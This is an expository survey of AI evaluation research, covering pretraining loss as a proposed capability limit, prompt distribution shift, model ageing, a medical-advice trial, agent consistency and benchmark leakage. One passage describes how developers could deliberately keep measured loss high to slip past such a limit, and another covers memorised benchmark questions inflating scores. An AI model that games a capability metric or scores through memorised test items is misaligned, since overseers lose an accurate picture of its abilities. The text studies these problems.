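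OpenAI measures the loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Using this loss as a measure of capability assumes that performance on this code predicts performance on very different work. It also assumes that later training won't change the relationship, because OpenAI measures the loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning. The loss-to-loss laws give some support to the first assumption but aren't evidence for or against the second.

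Anthropic's chief science officer replied in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. His figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists, compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

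| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

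These are a few selected models, so they show that loss can mislead but not how often. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's perplexity. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. If two models had the same perplexity but were released 18 months apart, the newer one would therefore score about 10 points higher.

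Ivanov also tested whether the choice of text matters. A critic had objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would favor them. Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three measurements were strongly correlated, and the main result was about the same with each. This is good evidence that perplexity on one broad kind of text predicts perplexity on another, at least among these models. Ivanov is less sure that the rate of 6.9 points a year applies to the leading closed models, or that it would stay the same if companies could no longer improve perplexity and put all their effort into later training.

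Loss and capability have also diverged over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The Epoch index showed no similar acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, hypothesise that this gap arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens.

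Losses are even harder to compare across companies, because the loss per token depends on the tokenizer. If two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 90 nats, the loss per token is 0.90 for a model that splits it into 100 tokens and 1.00 for one that splits it into 90. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes fixes this, but each company also uses its own private code. According to oaoage, Kaplan therefore considers only the slopes of the companies' curves comparable.

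The loss-to-loss law suggests that even slopes, such as a rate of 0.156 a year, are hard to compare between companies. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets, K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. If κ is close to 1, the same progress that lowers the loss by 0.10 on one company's code might lower it by 0.055 or 0.172 on another's. But K cancels when we divide one slope by another measured on the same code, so the finding that progress became seven times faster is easier to compare.

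A company could also raise its perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other model. The known relationship between loss and capability comes from models whose developers were trying to lower the loss. Under a limit, developers would have a reason to keep the measured loss high, and the relationship might no longer hold.

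## What happens when users and their prompts change?

The mix of prompts that a chatbot receives can change even if no user changes habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and compared them with a daily sample of everyone's conversations. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of all tasks to 49%, while requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users changed much less, and most of the shift came from new users, who had different habits from the start. A company that tested its chatbot only on established customers would therefore miss much of the shift.

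### Estimating a shift from samples

Nobody knows the true distribution of prompts, so a developer has to estimate the shift from samples, such as 1,000 prompts from the training data and 1,000 recent ones. Most methods first use a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar prompts usually get similar embeddings.

One approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) trains it on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P and Q are the same, the accuracy should be close to 50%. With equal numbers of texts from each, no classifier can have a true accuracy above ½ + ½ TV(P, Q), so a true accuracy of 69% means that total variation is at least 0.38. Small shifts take a lot of data to detect. With a true accuracy of 55% and a 5% false alarm rate, the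 paper's formula gives a 41% chance of detecting the shift with 200 test examples and a 94% chance with 1,000.

A classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones can have an accuracy near 50% even when the prompts have changed, because a simple classifier can miss complicated differences and a flexible one needs more training data. High accuracy doesn't necessarily mean there is a problem. If an app started adding "Sent from my phone" to every prompt, the classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, though the right answers would be the same as before.

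Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, requires no training. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two texts are:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. MMD is large when texts from the same collection resemble each other more than they resemble texts from the other collection. For characteristic kernels, MMD is zero only if P = Q, as *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) explains.

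The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Suppose the embedding is a single number that is −1 or 1 with equal probability under P and always 0 under Q. If the kernel multiplies the two numbers, MMD compares only the averages, which are both 0, so MMD is zero. The kernel exp(−(x − y)²/σ) gives an MMD² of 0.77 when σ is 1 but only 0.0003 when σ is 100. *Failing Loudly* (2018) sets σ to the median distance between points. It then uses a permutation test, which reshuffles the texts between the two samples many times to see how large MMD gets by chance. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) points out that a kernel that can in principle detect every difference may still need a very large sample. For example, a kernel that counts only identical texts as similar is almost useless for long prompts, which rarely repeat word for word.

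Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced a score for comparing machine-written text with human text, which others have since used for prompts. The method sorts the embeddings from both samples into clusters and counts how many texts from each sample fall into each cluster. This gives two histograms. To keep the KL divergence finite, the method compares each histogram with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

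( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 for identical histograms and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant c changes the score but not the ranking. Two samples with no cluster in common score 0.5 if c is 1, and 0.004 if c is 5, the recommended value. At c = 5, if two histograms match except for a share of each sample's texts in clusters that the other sample lacks, MAUVE is 0.79 when that share is 10%, 0.50 when it is 20%, and 0.05 when it is 60%.

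MAUVE can only detect differences that move texts between clusters. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) found that simple word embeddings worked as well for MAUVE as those from modern language models.

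All these estimates need a baseline from random splits, because two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. If 1,000 prompts from each sample fall into 100 clusters, a typical cluster has about ten from each, but it could easily have seven from one and thirteen from the other. A random split measures how large the score gets when there is no shift.

Many tests also assume that the examples are independent. *ASK-NN* (2026), which proposes a test based on nearest neighbours, notes that the tokens within a text are not. Prompts are not independent either if one person sends hundreds of similar ones. None of these methods can detect conditional shift from prompts alone.

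### Fine-tuning on the wrong users

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used such estimates in a large experiment called LENS. Their prompts came from WildChat, a dataset of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. LENS used the first prompt and answer from about 479,000 English conversations, after removing exact duplicates.

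The researchers divided these conversations in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal parts that they call months
- by user group, into eight groups based on when people first used the service and how many prompts they sent per day
- by location, into nine places such as California, Moscow and Tokyo

They then paired training data from one part with test prompts from another, which gave 192 settings (64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for location). They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

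The comparison model in each setting was an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test prompts but did not include them. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of prompts for which GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer.

| Training and test prompts differ in | MAUVE | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
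|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random split) | 0.96 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two collections share. Random splits score 0.57, and without that baseline, a score of 0.49 would look like a large shift. The average loss rate over all three kinds of shift is 73%. For user groups, the rate is 88% in the paper's introduction but 87% in its table of averages.

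The 73% is a loss rate, not a fall in accuracy, though the abstract describes it as a large drop in performance. If two models both answer every question correctly but one always explains a little better, the other has a loss rate of 100%. The loss rate also needs to be compared with the win rate. Leaving out ties, the oracle won 54% of the contests for time, a modest advantage, but 98% for user groups and 99% for location.

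The size of the shift doesn't explain this contrast, since user groups differ slightly less than months do by MAUVE, yet the loss rate is twice as high. Distance predicted the loss rate better within each kind of shift. Loss rates tended to rise with the gap between training and test months. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo had a loss rate of 77% on prompts from California, well below the average for location, and the two places were also unusually similar by MAUVE, at 0.54.

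Part of the contrast comes from how LENS defines the oracle. For shifts over time, the oracle's data come from every month up to and including the test month. When a model trained on months 0 to 3 is tested on prompts from month 7, half of the oracle's data also come from months 0 to 3, and only an eighth come from month 7. For shifts between user groups or locations, all of the oracle's data come from the same group or location as the test prompts, so the oracle has a much larger advantage.

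### Could something else explain the loss rates?

Both models in each comparison had the same number of training examples (10,000 for time and user groups, and 5,000 for location), so the amount of training data can't explain the results.

The quality of the example answers is a more serious concern. Overall, about 76% of WildChat's answers came from versions of GPT-3.5 and 24% from the stronger GPT-4, but the GPT-4 service was suspended from July to October 2023 and supplied most of the answers from January 2024. An oracle for a late month was therefore trained partly on better answers, which could explain some of its narrow advantage over a model trained on earlier months.

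This can't explain the results for user groups and locations. Each group provides training data in some settings and test prompts in others. If one group had better answers, a model trained on them would beat the other groups' oracles on those groups' prompts, and wins would be about as common as losses. But wins were only 1% or 2%.

GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), its kappa for agreement with the reference labels on hard comparisons was 0.309, compared with 0.606 for GPT-5.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer is equally likely to be better, a kappa of 0.309 means that GPT-4o chose correctly about 65% of the time. But random mistakes make wins and losses more even, so they can't produce a ratio of 88 to 1.

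A systematic preference in the judge could explain the gap between 44% and 37%. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first or second, and may favour text that resembles their own, as *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes. Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o to ignore the order of the answers but don't report swapping them. If the order was the same in every setting, a strong preference for one position would also have made the results for time lopsided, and they weren't. A weak preference could still explain some of the gap. A preference for long answers is less likely to matter, since *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that GPT-4o penalises padding.

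Repetition in the prompts is a more plausible explanation for part of the large effect. Users who sent many prompts often reused the same template, and removing exact duplicates leaves these near-copies in place. LENS drew the oracle's training data and the test prompts at random from the same group, so one person's prompts could be in both, and the oracle may have learned how to answer that person's usual request. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, revealed a cluster of WildChat conversations in which people asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

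The LENS paper's examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sports, which could easily be from the same fan. An example from Paris is in French, despite the restriction to English. So the effect of location may partly come from a few prolific users and, in some cases, from another language. Keeping all of a person's prompts on the same side of the split would show how much of the effect comes from repetition.

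LENS also has no random-split baseline for its loss rates. Two models trained on different random samples of WildChat should win about equally often, and testing this would reveal most problems with the contest itself. Without that baseline, LENS is good evidence that fine-tuning on one group's prompts can leave a model worse at serving another group, but weak evidence about how much worse.

The results apply best to companies that fine-tune a small model on their own chat logs. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones, but a doubling in size is little evidence of how frontier models would behave, since they are far larger and learn from a much wider range of conversations. WildChat's users are also unusual. Even among its least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% among the least active users of Bing Copilot. Hicke and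 Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents experienced users and contains many automated requests.

### How models age

A model can also become outdated even if its users stay the same, because the world and the text about it change. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied this with 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated them one month at a time. After each update, they tested the model on text from that month and from earlier and later months.

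The table gives the log-perplexity (for web pages, the average loss per token) of a model that learned only from new data at each update, minus that of a reference model trained on all the months together. The subtraction adjusts for some months' text being harder to predict than others'. Lower is better, and a negative number means the model did better than the reference.

| Test text | Earlier | Current | Later |
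|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| News | 0.071 | −0.001 | 0.099 |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.142 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.020 | −0.002 | 0.175 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

On web pages, perplexity is about 17% higher for later text than for current text (a difference of 0.156 in log perplexity), averaged over gaps from one month to more than eleven years. Performance worsened fastest on PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016. It hardly worsened by this measure on mathematics or on NumPy, a much older library. So users can learn little about a model's reliability from its training cutoff date unless they also know how quickly their subject changes.

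The models also forgot older material because each update trained them only on new text, and their excess loss on earlier web pages was 0.082. Using older pages for half of each update reduced that loss to 0.007, but raised the excess loss on current PyTorch documentation from −0.002 to 0.032. In a subject that changes quickly, training on old text also reinforces outdated answers.

Loss can rise because facts changed or just because people started writing about new things. To help separate these causes, Li and colleagues measured how well the models predicted proper nouns in Wikipedia. For passages that had changed since the previous edition, the excess loss rose from 0.026 on current text to 0.072 on later text. For unchanged passages, it rose from 0.031 to 0.056. The larger rise for changed passages suggests that new facts matter, but the unchanged passages were compared only with the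 previous edition, so they could still contain facts newer than the model.

A model's knowledge of a given month could also keep improving for years after it had trained on that month's web pages, probably because later pages repeat and discuss the same facts. A model may therefore know much less about the last months before its cutoff than about earlier ones. These tests measured small models' loss, not the accuracy of their answers, and the models had no search engine to look up recent facts.

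### When members of the public ask for medical advice

Test questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, but real users may leave out important information. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical situations and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible.

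Each participant read a description as though it were about themselves, then decided what to do and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

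| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people who used models did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts show two places where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, although they had named one in 91% to 99% of cases when given the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average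 of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants weren't good at telling which ones were correct.

Only the first of these losses is a domain shift in the model's input, from complete descriptions by doctors to partial ones by patients. A model can't fix this just by knowing more medicine, because the missing symptom may be the one that matters. It would have to ask for the symptom, as a doctor does. The models also reacted to small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

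The scoring may exaggerate the gap for conditions. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose answers were scored the same way. The participants were also imagining an illness, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully or be too distressed to do so.

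All three models date from 2024, and today's models are much stronger. More medical knowledge alone might not help much, since the older models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full description. Better questions and clearer advice might help, but testing that would require a new trial with people.

Benchmark scores did not predict the trial's results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the medical conditions in the trial, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people who used it got the corresponding scenario right.

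The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. How often they did so in a given scenario showed no relationship with how often people did. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. A simulated user is itself a generative model, and here the distribution of its messages and decisions matched the public's poorly.

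## Why does a high benchmark score not ensure reliability in use?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its tasks come from a distribution that may differ from both the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. A high score can mislead because users bring a different mix of tasks, or because the test questions leaked into the training data. It can also mislead without any domain shift, if a model's answers vary from run to run or the answer key is wrong.

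### One model, two users

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of coding tasks and 60% of legal tasks. On a benchmark that is 80% coding and 20% legal, it scores

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

A user whose work is 80% legal and 20% coding gets

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

If the tasks are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 28% on the benchmark's mix and 2% on the user's.

This is covariate shift, so anyone who knows the two success rates can correct for it. The corrected estimate is less precise. If the benchmark has 1,000 tasks, only 200 of them are legal, and the margin of error grows from about 2 points for the 88% to about 5 points for the 67%. The correction also assumes that the user's legal tasks are like the benchmark's.

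*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on yes-or-no questions about short passages and 55.2% on high-school multiple-choice questions. Its overall success rate would therefore be about 87% for a user who asked 10% high-school questions and 90% yes-or-no questions, but 59% if those proportions were reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so its success rate would fall only from 89% to 85%. These mixes are hypothetical. GPT-4o's low score on the high-school questions may be partly due to the answer format or the scoring, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82% on the same questions.

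Xingyu Zhao (2026) concludes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability is specific to a user and their conditions of use. Software engineers define reliability as the probability of providing the required service without failure under stated conditions. Those conditions include the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of request occurs and corresponds to the deployment distribution Q for a particular user. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, since a cautious refusal may satisfy one user and be useless to another. The large differences between user groups in LENS give this view some support.

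Zhao also separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often users will encounter them. An old study of nine IBM software products found that about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a benchmark of difficult questions can expose weaknesses well without measuring how much they matter to a given user.

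A claim about reliability has to be more specific than a benchmark score. In one of Zhao's examples, a company accepts a customer-support model only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure. Even with no serious failures, it would need 119 independent test conversations that are a fair sample of its customers' disputes. Zhao proposes a research programme, not a tested method. Estimating Q is difficult because conversations are private and people's habits change.

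### Doing the same task again

Variation between runs matters most for agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers and booking systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., ICML 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change or refund a booking, and checks whether the agent leaves the airline's database in the right state.

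Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- they reworded the instructions, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users
- they injected faults into the tools, such as time-outs and server errors
- they changed the tools' interfaces, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber"

If an agent solves a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

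(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 − p(1 − p)/¼, where p is the agent's probability of success on a task, p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, and ¼ is the largest value that variance can take. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A benchmark's score on this measure is the average over its tasks.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency across repeated runs. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a consistency score of 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can solve, but the second could fail any task. Consistency estimates from five runs are imprecise and tend to be too high. For a task with a 90% success rate, the average estimate is 0.71, while the true value is 0.64.

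Outcome consistency was still low for all 15 models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and on GAIA their computing use varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their behaviour more variable.

The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and changed interfaces. But the fault test was mild, because only about 2% of tool calls ended in an error that the agent had to handle. Faults struck 20% of calls, and the testing program retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive retries. The high scores show that agents can cope with occasional errors, but they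 don't show whether agents could cope with an unreliable system.

Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more on GAIA, where several models lost a lot, than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little. One possible reason is that an airline request in τ-bench allows only a few sensible actions, while a slight misreading of an open question in GAIA can lead to a different web search. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and the filter described in the paper removed only formatting errors and very short texts, so some failures may be due to paraphrases that left out a detail. Older models could be far more sensitive. Zhao cites a study of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, in which formatting changes that kept the meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

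The agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Recent models, especially Claude models, were clearly better calibrated. But their ability to rate successes above failures generally improved only on τ-bench, and on GAIA some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, for most models, picking the answers an agent was most confident about was no better than picking at random.

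Newer models broke the airline's rules less often, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues combined the other measures into an overall reliability score but kept safety separate, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

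### When the answer key is wrong

An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline part of τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. When they compared these with the full set, accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 tasks, and so was calibration for almost every agent.

Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks in every run with 100% confidence, but the answer key is wrong for five of them. The agent scores 90% and appears overconfident by 10 points. Its outcome consistency is still 1, because the same five answers are marked wrong each time. Repeating a test therefore can't reveal a faulty key. In the real comparison, too, correcting the tasks did not reliably raise consistency or robustness.

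### Is reliability more than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability will follow automatically once models are capable enough. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time. They reply that users can reweight or leave out any measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

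They also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, one way of connecting the models to tools on each, and a language model to judge safety. Their choice of measures was partly subjective. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, to zero where possible, so agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy may be less reliable than these results suggest.

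More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether the engineers' definition of reliability works for agents at all. Zhao wants to keep it and describe the conditions of use in more detail. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent on the open web has no fixed distribution of tasks, no fixed environment and no single meaning of failure, so the probability in that definition isn't yet well defined. Zhao's approach fits a billing chatbot, since a company can describe what it has to do, but Rabanser's fits a general assistant better, because nobody can list everything that people might ask of it. However, users can't work out from the scores in Rabanser's approach how often the agent will fail.

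### Easy questions, sixteen times

Inconsistency also affects the newest models on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, which test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. Each model answered each question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate its chance of answering all four questions in a family four times each without an error.

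The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average on the stricter measure was only 86%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, maths and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
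| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Models with higher accuracy on single tries were also more consistent here, which gives some support to the view that reliability follows capability. But a small difference in accuracy can come with a large difference in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra is less than 7 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on single tries, but 29 points ahead when all 16 tries must succeed. Part of that gap comes from the penalty for refusals. Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and its score would be about 67% without the penalty.

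If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. If a model got 97% of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, with the failures spread randomly over the families, all 16 would be right 89% of the time. The observed 86% is much closer to the second case, so the best models' errors come mostly from questions they consistently get wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied between runs.

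When one of the better models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four versions of the question, and different models often failed on the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. Random variation can't explain that. More likely, a change that looked trivial to people made that version harder for models.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72%. The share depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which included a picture. More reasoning helped little with vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for all 16 answers from 55% to 98% on maths and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. *HumanSightBench*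 (2026), with 2,876 short-answer questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

These results don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. That makes the exam a search for faults in Zhao's sense. Individual volunteers, working without tools, answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. The volunteers saw only one question from each family and answered it once, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right.

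### Familiar questions with new numbers

In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the question as written. Researchers can test for this by changing questions from a public benchmark. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic used variants of problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, to test whether high scores reflected stable reasoning.

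Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the idea in June 2026. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the total is 72. Their program turned this into 30 friends and a fifth as many, which makes 36. The calculation has the same form and the numbers stay small. They applied the method to GSM8K and to two sets of shorter, more regular problems. The table gives accuracy on the changed questions:

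| Model | GSM8K | MAWPS | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Changing only the numbers did little harm when the problems were short and direct. The GSM8K results look worse, but some of the drop could be ordinary variation. Barker and colleagues started from questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly, so they describe its 87.8% as a drop of about 12 points from 100%. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each question, it will score about 90%, not 100%, when asked again, unchanged, the questions it got right the first time. Asking GPT-OSS the original questions a second time would measure this effect.

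The 100% is not the earlier score of the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4, which had scored 83% and 81% on the full sample of original GSM8K questions. The program also had trouble rewriting the longer problems, and only 39% of the GSM8K questions passed its checks. Some faulty ones may remain, since people did not check them all. These results are therefore reasonable evidence that these open models are sensitive to changes in longer problems, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

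### Leaked questions

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training can score well by remembering them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If the model then wrote out a test question that was not in the prompt, in full and with its answer, they counted that question as leaked.

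By this measure, 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, along with 80% of GSM8K and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The model reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of the problems. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% for HumanEval, 1% for GSM8K and zero for OpenBookQA.

The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction underestimates ability, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%, but only 20% of the questions remained eligible for credit. It must therefore have answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Even 86%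 may overstate its ability, since a model can remember a question without writing it out in this test.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much a model's accuracy rises when benchmark information leaks into its training data. Each of 2,048 new database and programming tasks offered four possible values, and only a private list showed which was right, so a model without the list could do no better than 25%. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the private facts for a different half of the tasks, then compared their accuracy on the same tasks. Training on a task's private fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost as large after Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after a change to the data's structure or the programming interface. Rewording a benchmark therefore doesn't remove the advantage of a leak. The gains may differ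 in size on ordinary benchmarks, where a capable model can often work out the answer without a leak.

### When a model recognises the test

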